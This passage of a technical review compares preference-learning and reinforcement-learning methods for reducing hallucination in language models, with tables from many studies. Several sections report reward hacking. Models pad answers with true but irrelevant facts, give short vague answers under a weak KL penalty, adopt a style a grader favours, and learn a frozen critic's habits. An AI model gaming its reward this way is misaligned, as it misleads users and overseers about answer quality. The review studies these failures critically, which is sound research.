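Summaries and medical reports offer a fairer test of unsupported claims, because the model is given the evidence as a document or image. Automatic checkers still make many mistakes on these tasks. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) deals with this by using two weak checkers and keeping only the pairs they rank the same way. One checker measures how similar a summary is in meaning to its source, and the other measures whether the source implies the summary. They disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs.

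Discarding the pairs on which two checkers disagree can make the remaining rankings more accurate. If each checker ranks 80% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs and rank about 94% of the rest correctly. Real checkers tend to fail on the same difficult sentences, so their accuracy on the remaining pairs is probably lower. In the experiments, discarding the disputed pairs improved the result in 11 of 16 settings and made it slightly worse in the other five.

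Ye and colleagues tested four models on one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and Reddit posts. They scored the summaries with AlignScore, a checker they had not used for training. All four models improved on both datasets. On the news articles, BART, an older and smaller model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, and Llama 3.2 rose from 86.1 to 88.7.

The study also gives direct evidence that pairing similar answers helps. BART scored 86.6 after training on pairs of almost identical summaries, but only 72.0 when one summary in each pair came from random sampling and was worded quite differently. But similar pairs need accurate labels. An earlier method assumed that summaries from beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step, were always more accurate than those built by choosing the most likely word each time. Training on these labels lowered BART's score from 61.9 to 36.3.

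The new summaries were more accurate but also more abstract, and they left out details that might have been wrong. An LLM judge preferred the summaries from supervised fine-tuning in seven of eight cases because they included more detail. Ye and colleagues call some of this extra detail unnecessary, which is plausible for a one-sentence summary, but leaving out details could do more harm in a discharge letter.

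Reports on chest X-rays often compare the image with an earlier one, and models trained on them learn to write "unchanged" or "worse than before" even when they have seen only one image. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to discourage this. They had GPT-4 remove such comparisons from almost 20,000 real reports, changing "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present" and deleting lines with no other content. The edited report was the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. The radiologist's comparison was true when written, but a model without the earlier scan would have no basis for it.

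They also tried giving less weight to the lines that GPT-4 had left unchanged, an earlier method similar to masking. They counted references to earlier scans using a list of 43 words and word fragments, such as "unchanged" and "prior". Experts who did not know which model had written each report then reviewed 33 cases.

| Training | Lines citing an earlier scan, per report | Reports with a major error, expert review |
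|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| Plain DPO | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, unchanged lines at half weight | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, unchanged lines ignored | 0.39 | 70% |

The supervised model is an especially good baseline because it was trained on the same edited reports. Its behaviour hardly changed, so the improvement depended on the contrast between good and bad versions, not just on cleaner examples. A model could avoid the words on a list by rephrasing, but the experts' counts also fell, from 0.97 lines per report to between 0.30 and 0.52.

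The version with the fewest invented comparisons had the most reports with major errors. The difference, 28 of 33 reports (85%) against 21 (64%), could be partly chance, although one of the two automatic measures of clinical accuracy also fell significantly. Plain DPO did not change the rate of major errors. About two-thirds of its reports still contained a mistake that would probably affect the patient's care, so reducing one kind of invention did not make the reports safe to use. GPT-4 had also missed about 40% of the references in the training data, so better editing might reduce invented comparisons further.

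### Fixed pairs and a changing model

DPO keeps using the same pairs while the model changes. If the model wrote the answers itself, the pairs are at first a sample of its output. Later it may make different mistakes, or avoid mistakes in ways that no pair covers. The loss does not show this, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers in each pair. It can fall while both answers become less likely, which shifts probability to other answers that nobody has checked.

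Preference pairs may work less well when another model wrote the answers. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on pairs written by InternLM2, 59.4% of its sentences were correct, compared with 77.5% when the pairs came from Llama itself. A model that has changed a lot during training is in a similar position, because its old answers are no longer typical of what it writes. F-DPO has this mismatch from the start, because its pairs come from an existing collection.

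The published figures also tend to come from a well-chosen stopping point in training. Banerjee and colleagues saved a version of each model every 2,000 steps and tested the one that had the best balance of accuracy and invented comparisons on separate validation data. This is sensible, but the results don't show what further training would have done.

One advantage of fixed pairs is that the checker never scores the model's new answers during training, so the model gets no reward for phrasing that the checker wrongly rates as accurate. The lack of obvious reward hacking in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a checker would stay reliable under stronger optimisation. To test this, developers have to score new answers as the model changes, as in the online RL work by Chen and colleagues, which uses DPO on length-matched pairs as a baseline.

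## Experiments with a factuality reward during reinforcement learning

Online RL scores the model's new answers throughout training, so the model has thousands of chances to find answers that score well without being more useful to a reader. In most experiments so far, a factuality reward has cut the share of unsupported claims, often by a lot, but keeping the answers detailed and relevant has been harder.

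### Hallucination in reasoning models

RL aimed at other goals may make hallucination worse, which is one motive for this work. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and developers usually train them with RL on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues at Meta compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers. They used six sets of questions that call for long answers, scored the claims with VeriScore, and asked GPT-4o which answer was better overall.

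| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise than their counterparts, but GPT-4o usually chose the reasoning models' answers. QwQ made more supported claims than its counterpart, while DeepSeek-R1 made fewer.

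In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found a similar pattern on three question-answering tests. On TruthfulQA, 45.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were truthful, compared with 53.0% of DeepSeek-V3's. Some of the larger gaps probably have other causes. A small model trained to imitate R1's reasoning scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing between two answers would score about 50%, which suggests that many of its outputs contained no usable answer. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so training a model to reason doesn't always make it hallucinate more.

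These comparisons are between finished products that differ in several ways, so they can't show that RL caused the difference. Li and Ng offer a theoretical explanation. If a model receives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of its gradient estimate, relative to the square of the mean, is (1 − p)/p. This ratio is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%, so learning from questions that the model rarely gets right is very noisy. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so training doesn't push it to change. This theory explains why RL can fail to remove errors better than why RL would add them. The Meta researchers suggest a simpler cause, which is that rewards for mathematics and code don't measure factuality.

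### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

The Meta researchers then trained a reasoning model of their own, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

Here F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original Llama model, which writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

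The researchers added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also makes very short answers less attractive. Adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the first term from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2) on average, so it raises the term if p > F/(T + 1). An answer with one supported claim scores 0.5 on this term, so a second claim raises it on average if that claim is more likely than not to be supported. For the model with five possible claims, at confidences of 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, expected plain precision is highest with one claim, while the expected value of this version is highest with three. The effect is smaller in long answers. If 30 of 40 claims are supported, the threshold for adding another is 73% instead of 75%.

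VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, which was a practical obstacle, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. They had another model write 7,000 training questions that resembled real users' requests, such as how credit card interest is calculated. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and fine-tuned Llama on the most precise answer to each, mainly to teach it the reasoning format. They used the other 4,000 for either DPO or GRPO.

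| Llama-3.1-8B, average of six test sets | Factual precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and GRPO reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o liked the DPO model's answers much less than the original model's. With GRPO, precision rose by 23 points, supported claims also rose, and overall quality did not suffer. (The original model's results on the six sets average 24.1 supported claims, not the published 23.5, so the rise is closer to 20% than to the reported 23%.)

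The results varied somewhat between the sets included in the averages. On two of the sets, LongFact and FAVA, the number of supported claims hardly changed, so precision rose almost entirely because there were fewer unsupported claims. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. This was also the only set on which GPT-4o slightly preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's, which suggests that some of the added facts were not very useful.

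One published example compares answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York before and after training. The original model invented a founder, a deadly riot and a psychiatric post for the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The trained model left all of this out and gave the hospital's address and its origin as an almshouse in 1736. But it gave both facts twice, and filled other lines with remarks such as that the hospital had adapted to the needs of the city. The second answer is better for a reader, though it is less informative than its length suggests.

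### True facts that don't answer the question

To see what each part of the reward did, the Meta researchers trained separate models with different weights:

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
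| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained with the reward for precision and detail scored best on the usual measures of factuality, with the highest precision and 63% more supported claims than the original model. But it had the lowest win rate, because it had learned to add general facts that were true but had little to do with the question.

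In an early experiment, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then offered information on immigration law instead and gave a long series of correct facts about it. VeriScore would rate this answer highly because it checks whether claims are supported, but not whether they are relevant to the question.

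Adding the judge's preference to the precision reward largely fixed this problem. The win rate rose from 43.5% to 54.4%, while precision fell by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims per answer fell by one. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much to the reward as ten points of precision. However, with a larger reward for detail, the win rate fell below 50% again.

The model in the main results uses only the precision and relevance rewards, with λ set to zero, so its extra detail did not come from the term that rewards detail. Even rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims. This is surprising, since it should favour short answers, and the researchers report that a factuality reward on its own made answers much shorter in their experiments. The KL penalty and the extra 1 in the denominator may have helped. Some of the differences between rows may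 also be ordinary variation between training runs. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, which seems very small for such a large change.

These results also help explain why DPO did badly on overall quality. The researchers ranked its preference pairs by precision alone, so the closest comparison is GRPO rewarded for precision alone, which won 43.5% of comparisons to DPO's 37.8%. This 5.7-point difference is about a third of the gap between DPO and the main model. The rest of the gap came from adding relevance to the reward, and DPO might have gained as much from preference pairs that also reflected relevance.

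### One verdict on the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by a different team (Chen and colleagues), tests Binary RAR, which gives no reward to an answer that contradicts the retrieved web pages. The checker, Qwen3-32B, assesses the answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. It compares the answer with eight passages from pages the researchers collected in advance. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming.

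| Qwen3-8B | Long-form hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, LLM judge's score | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR reduced hallucination the most and kept the model's other abilities intact. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about four correct ones would have remained, so it was very good at choosing which to drop. However, the biographies contained hardly any new correct information, so most of the improvement came from omitting claims.

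The test was also reasonably independent of the reward. The reward penalises claims that web pages contradict, while the hallucination rate comes from FActScore, which counts every unsupported claim as an error. A model that only replaced contradicted claims with ones that no page mentions would have improved little on this measure.

On short questions, responses that expressed uncertainty also received a reward of 1. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so training had not removed factual knowledge.

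The comparison with VeriScore does not show that an all-or-nothing reward is better than a well-designed continuous one. The VeriScore reward in these experiments was the share of supported claims, apparently without the relevance term from Meta's reward. Meta's model trained on precision alone had the same weakness, and adding relevance removed it. The fall in AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2 therefore shows the danger of rewarding precision alone. The researchers stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because further training reduced quality. On WildHallucinations, one of the two long-form tests, the two methods had almost the same hallucination rate (29.5% for VeriScore and 29.2% for Binary RAR).

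Results with other rewards suggest that Binary RAR's success depends on more than its yes-or-no form. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward, with 1 for any score above 0.5, still reduced the quality of the answers. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents did not contradict also reduced quality and led the model to add true but less relevant statements. When the same checker rated answers from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in a style that the checker favoured.

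### Why a weak KL penalty led to short answers

Binary RAR worked only with a strong enough KL penalty. When the penalty coefficient β was 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which reduced both its hallucination rate and its AlpacaEval score. Its answers stayed informative when β was 0.003.

A short answer contains few claims that the checker could mark as wrong, and only the KL penalty favours a longer one. Both values of β, 0.001 and 0.003, are so small that their ideal solutions should be nearly identical, so the difference must come from how a real network learns. An update that makes one short answer more likely probably makes short answers more likely in general. If training compares rewards within a group, as GRPO does, the advantages are zero when every answer in the group passes. Only the KL penalty then acts on the model, and it pulls the model back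 towards its old style three times as strongly at 0.003 as at 0.001.

The ICML 2026 version of the paper covers more models. The run at β = 0.001 shows that models can cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers, although that version's summary for general readers says they "can't". A developer who uses this reward must therefore check the length and content of the answers, and may need a new value of β for each model.

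### Rewarding overall quality

The LLM judge's score was the only reward in the Binary RAR experiments that increased long-form hallucination, from 61.9% to 65.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 66.2% to 68.1% in Qwen3-4B. These increases are small, but they fit with GPT-4o's preference for reasoning models that hallucinate more. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one answer, the judge raised its score by only 0.1, giving more weight to how much the answer covered.

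Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, used ArmoRM, a reward model trained on general preferences, to train Qwen3-8B to write biographies with a fixed length of four or eight sentences. Factual precision fell from 70% to 65% in the four-sentence biographies but rose from 65% to 72% in the eight-sentence ones. A general quality reward therefore doesn't always increase hallucination, but it is an unreliable way to reduce it. It seems more useful as a safeguard alongside a factuality reward, as in Meta's model.

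### A separate reward for each claim

Both main methods give a whole answer one score. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards individual claims. In its method, RLFH, the policy splits its own answer into claims, compares each claim with retrieved Wikipedia text, and rates the claim's informativeness from 1 to 5. Correct claims get a positive reward and false or unverifiable claims get a negative one, and both are larger for more informative claims. RLFH assigns the reward to the last token of the claim. Each sentence also receives a bonus that increases with its informativeness, but at a decreasing rate.

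The researchers trained two models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and tested the models on biographies and other tasks. They also tried giving the reward once per sentence or once per answer, one of the few direct tests of where to place the penalty.

| Biographies | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
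| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 20.9 | 23.1 | 46.7% | 73% |
| Reward per answer | 20.2 | 20.0 | 49.3% | 65% |
| Reward per sentence | 19.7 | 18.4 | 50.6% | 64% |
| Reward per claim | 17.5 | 15.5 | 52.3% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 17.6 | 12.5 | 48.7% | 84% |
| Reward per answer | 15.9 | 9.3 | 51.6% | 88% |
| Reward per sentence | 17.1 | 10.8 | 52.0% | 92% |
| Reward per claim | 17.3 | 11.0 | 55.8% | 79% |

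Rewarding each claim gave the highest precision for both models, but it also made both decline the most requests. The precision figures average over answers and leave out refusals, so a model can raise them by declining to write about the most obscure people. This may explain much of the result for Llama. When all its claims are counted together, 61% were supported with a reward per claim or per sentence, and 63% with a reward per answer. For Qwen, the reward per claim still gave the highest precision by this count, though the answers lost detail.

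The choice of checker affected detail more than the placement of the reward did. When DeepSeek-V2-Lite checked Llama's claims instead of Llama, the trained model's biographies shrank to 5.7 supported and 2.6 unsupported claims. A checker based on Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same effect. But neither the DeepSeek checker nor one based on Llama made the Qwen model's biographies much shorter, so the outcome depends on the combination of checker and model being trained.

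Using the policy as its own checker takes little compute, but the policy could learn to approve its own mistakes, a risk Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The retrieved text offers some protection, and the final tests still showed an improvement when scored by Qwen2.5-72B, a separate and much larger model.

### Checking only the most doubtful claim

Checking every claim in every answer takes a lot of computation, so RLAC, the method of Wu and colleagues, checks only one claim per answer. A second language model acts as a critic and picks out a claim that is probably wrong, which FActScore then checks. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer gets 0; if it is true, the rewards are reversed. A perfect critic would find a false claim whenever there was one, so the writing model would be rewarded only for answers with no errors. Wu and colleagues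 used repeated rounds of DPO on newly written answers, but note that GRPO or PPO would also work.

Qwen3-8B was trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. In eight-sentence biographies, training with the critic reduced unsupported claims from 12.0 to 3.0 and raised supported claims from 22.5 to 24.3. Checking every claim, with the method of Tian and colleagues, resulted in 3.8 unsupported and 25.1 supported claims but took almost six times as many checks. The two methods performed about equally well, so the critic's main advantage is that it needs fewer checks.

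In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones. Qwen3-4B's precision then fell from 62% to 61%, so the gains depended on real information about which claims were wrong. Few other studies include this control.

They also tested what happens if the critic stops learning:

| Qwen3-4B, eight-sentence biographies | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
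|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |

Training with the frozen critic gave slightly higher precision, but the writer model lost almost two supported claims, while the one trained with the learning critic gained two. The writer had learned what kinds of claims the frozen critic tended to pick. By the end of training, about 81% of the frozen critic's picks were correct, compared with about 60% for the critic that kept learning. Fixing the number of sentences did not prevent this loss of detail, because the number of facts in a sentence can vary.

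### Penalties inside the reasoning

For reasoning models, a developer can also check the chain of thought. Li and Ng split it into sentences and compare each with Wikipedia text supplied with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the text implies it, −1 if the text contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. They add the average score to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Their method, FSPO, also reverses the sign of the advantage for some sentences. If an answer has an advantage of −1.2, GRPO would make all of it less likely, but FSPO changes the advantage to +1.2 for sentences that the text implies. In an answer with a positive advantage, it makes the advantage negative for sentences that the text contradicts.

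Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematical problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38% to 58%, and accuracy on HaluEval rose from 48% to 83%. Much of this improvement could come from RL in general, since the starting model had not been trained as an assistant and its score on school mathematics also rose, from 65% to 90%. But FSPO also did better on HaluEval than GRPO with the same two rewards, which did not change the direction of the training update for individual sentences. This comparison is better evidence that it matters where the penalty is applied. Using 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 gave worse results.

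Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also reward facts in the reasoning, but only when the final answer is wrong. Leaving aside a separate reward for the correct format, the rule is:

- a correct answer earns 2
- a wrong answer earns −1 + min(supported facts in the reasoning / 15, 1)

This reward does not penalise unsupported claims. It gives wrong answers partial credit for detail, and a chain of thought with 15 supported facts and 30 false ones earns as much as one with the 15 supported facts alone. Errors in the reasoning behind a correct answer do not reduce the reward either.

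The factuality reward produced only small gains. Training that included it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted from 1.9% to 4.6%. The model had previously been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 4.1%, and the full training without the factuality reward reached 4.0%. On the other two factual tests, the reward added less than half a point.

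Neither study tested long answers, so it is unclear whether more accurate reasoning would lead to fewer unsupported claims in a biography or a medical summary. Meta's model reasons before it writes, but the reward checks only the final answer. The researchers also didn't use the same reward to train a version that answers without reasoning first, so the contribution of the reasoning is unknown.

### Small models and automatic scores

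The detailed results all come from open models with four to eight billion parameters. Such models know relatively little and make many false claims, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. For example, Qwen3-8B began with a hallucination rate of 76% in biographies. A larger model has fewer errors to remove and may be better at finding weaknesses in a checker. The experiments don't show which effect would matter more.

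Automatic systems produced all the long-form scores, which is a bigger weakness. Meta's researchers used different language models for the VeriScore checks in training and in testing, which guards against a policy that exploits one model's quirks. But both versions split and check claims in the same way and search for evidence with Google, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. RLAC used FActScore for both training and testing. Binary RAR's tests were more independent because they used a different method from the reward.

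In human checks, Tian and colleagues found that FActScore had overstated one of their improvements by about half. If VeriScore overstated Meta's 23-point gain in precision by the same proportion, the true gain would be about 15 points, which is still large. But the overstatement could be greater in online RL, because the policy has far more opportunity to adapt to the checker.

The Meta researchers acknowledge that they did no human validation because of its cost, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 100 answers from the original model and 100 from the trained one would cost about $800, though their longer answers would cost somewhat more. The researchers used 40 high-end graphics processors to train the model and another 32 to run the checker. Having people check 200 answers would not measure the 23-point improvement precisely, but it should show whether most of it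 was real.

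## Experiments that reward a model for staying within its own knowledge

Factuality training seems to add few facts to a model. Binary RAR, for example, removed about 16 false claims from the average biography but added hardly any correct ones. Some researchers therefore aim to train a model to state the facts it has already learned and to leave out or hedge other claims. The reward can then come from an estimate of the model's knowledge, which takes far fewer resources than a web search for every claim.

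A model can have low confidence in a true claim or high confidence in a false one, so rewarding it for staying within its own knowledge may remove useful claims from its answers and reinforce false ones. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate what the model knows and how much outside evidence they use to do it.

### Grading its own claims

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, had Llama models grade biographies they had written. GPT-3.5 split each biography into atomic claims and wrote a question for each one. The researchers then gave the Llama model the question with the claim as a proposed answer, and had it choose between "True" and "False". The claim's score was the probability the model gave to "True", and the biography's score was the average over all its claims. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer its higher-scoring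 biographies. Unlike the confidence score that Tian and colleagues used, this score depends on what the biography claims.

The untrained models were overconfident, so the researchers first trained them to grade answers as true or false. They sampled the models' answers to questions with known solutions, using about 50,000 prompts from Wikipedia and 32,500 from a collection of tests, and used those solutions to teach the models which answers were right. The final grades therefore don't depend only on the model's own knowledge.

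| Llama 2 7B, biographies | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5% |
| Ranking of Tian and colleagues | 12.6 | 16.2 | 42.7% |
| Self-grading, untaught | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7% |
| Self-grading, after lessons in grading | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5% |

The best version raised precision by six points, but only because supported claims in its biographies increased faster than unsupported claims, which also rose. With the older Llama 1, unsupported claims fell from 16.9 to 13.5 and supported claims rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their small number of training prompts may explain why Tian and colleagues' ranking did worse here than in the original study.

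### A checklist of facts the model can state

Like factual precision, an average of self-assigned grades has a weakness: a model can raise it by saying less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, counter this with a reward for coverage. In their method, KLCF, the base model first answers each training question eight times, and a larger model compares the claims in these answers with Wikipedia. After duplicates and minor points are removed, the supported claims form a checklist of about ten facts that the base model can state correctly.

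During GRPO training, a small checker marks each item on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. Two rewards follow:

checklist recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

If an answer gets six of ten listed facts right, contradicts two and omits two, its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 0.75. Padding the answer with true but irrelevant facts doesn't improve either figure, because those facts aren't on the list.

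The checklist can't detect false claims about anything it doesn't cover, so KLCF adds a truthfulness reward model. This is a copy of the base model trained on the base model's own claims, some supported by Wikipedia and some refuted. It scores each claim in an answer from 0 to 1, and the average is the third reward. In the main experiment, this average had a weight of one half and the checklist rewards had a quarter each. Smaller terms rewarded general quality and the right format, and penalised excessive length.

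The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B with different combinations. LongFact is a set of questions that call for detailed answers. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 64.

| Reward | Precision, biographies | Precision, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | Preferred to base model, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
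| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

The truthfulness reward alone gave the highest precision, but on another test, LongWiki, it cut recall from 66% to 37%. The checklist alone added detail without making the answers more accurate on LongFact. Combining the two improved both measures, though precision on LongFact rose by only two points. Judging from the averages, supported claims on LongFact rose from about 39 to 50 per answer, and unsupported claims rose from about 18 to 21.

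The high preference rates deserve some caution because answers grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 during training, and the judge, GPT-4.1, was instructed to consider comprehensiveness. One published example shows both improvement and padding. Asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, an ordinary Qwen model gave the wrong date of birth, Oxford college and American law school. After KLCF training, it got all three right but added several paragraphs of generalities about her work with charities and legal bodies.

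Other rewards for detail can do nearly as well as KLCF. Starting from a model that had already learned to reason, the researchers compared KLCF with a reward that combined FActScore and the number of claims. On LongFact, KLCF reached 78% precision and 67% recall, compared with 76% and 65% for the alternative. KLCF's clearest advantage is speed. After a one-off preparation of about 20 hours, computing its rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore.

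### Reward models that distrust the unfamiliar

A reward model trained on facts it doesn't know may learn to overrate unfamiliar claims. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. When a training example depends on knowledge the model lacks, the model can't learn why the label is right, but it can learn which labels usually go with unfamiliar material. After training, it guesses the same way on unfamiliar questions.

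The researchers tested the idea on short questions with Llama 2 7B. Models trained to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions did the same on new ones. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the models abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Similarly, when all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were true, the model also gave high scores to unfamiliar answers that were false. Lin and colleagues' result with biographies written from documents fits the same explanation.

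For long answers, the researchers trained two reward models based on Llama 2 7B. The standard one learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which has more knowledge than Llama. Many details in those answers were true but unfamiliar to Llama, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar details high scores. The other, which the researchers call conservative, learned from Llama's own answers. These are mostly wrong where Llama lacks knowledge, so unfamiliar details came with low scores. FActScore supplied the labels for both models, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Under that scoring, a claim raises the expected score if it has more than a 60% chance of being true.

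| Share of facts that were true | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| RL, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two RL models produced about the same number of true facts, so the difference came from false claims. For an obscure puppet show, *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described the show only as a series of short films with puppets, which is vague and nearly right (it was a television series).

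Conservatism may not explain the whole gap, because the conservative reward model was trained on the kind of answers it later scored, while the standard one was trained on another model's writing. A fairer test would also train a reward model on Llama-style answers that include true facts outside Llama's knowledge.

### Rewards from internal activations

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may be a better indicator of whether a claim is true than the model's stated confidence. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used activations to train Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input, on labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced with the help of web searches.

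One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false. When that probability is high, the model reviews the claim separately and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the error. The reward is their estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. During training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can't increase its reward by changing its own activations.

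The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those points came from the trained model's ordinary answers. The rest came from retractions and corrections inserted while the model was still writing, which contributed 35 points by making the remainder of the answer more accurate and 13 by resolving errors. Even without this training, Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the probes and inserted corrections.

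The 10% reduction in errors is small, but the model achieved it without saying less, which is unusual. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. The reduction was a side effect, because the reward applied only to retractions and corrections. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so some of the gain could reflect Gemini's own mistakes.

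In use, the probes caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. The trained model corrected 22% of the errors the probes caught and properly retracted another 36%, which together make up about a third of all its hallucinations. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

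The researchers also compared the probes with Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings of its corrections. With 256 attempts to choose from, selecting by probe succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting by rating. This is good evidence that a model's activations can contain information about accuracy that its stated ratings don't reflect.

### Marking doubtful steps before answering

A reasoning model can consider a doubtful fact without putting it in the final answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, train models to make this separation, which they call calibration-aware generation. They prepare the training data in three steps:

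1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against web search results. The step gets the label "reliable" if the supported share reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer using facts from reliable steps only. It softens or removes everything else and may not add information.

Supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts then teaches the model to write the reasoning, the labels and the careful answer in a single output. After training, the model labels its own steps without a search. Smaller models go through a second round of training, called distillation, in which a larger trained model guides them token by token on answers they write themselves.

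The researchers compared this with GRPO using two rewards from earlier work, Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward from Meta's researchers, and with a method that teaches models to refuse when they are likely to be wrong. The table shows averages across five sets of questions, and the combined score is F1@K.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
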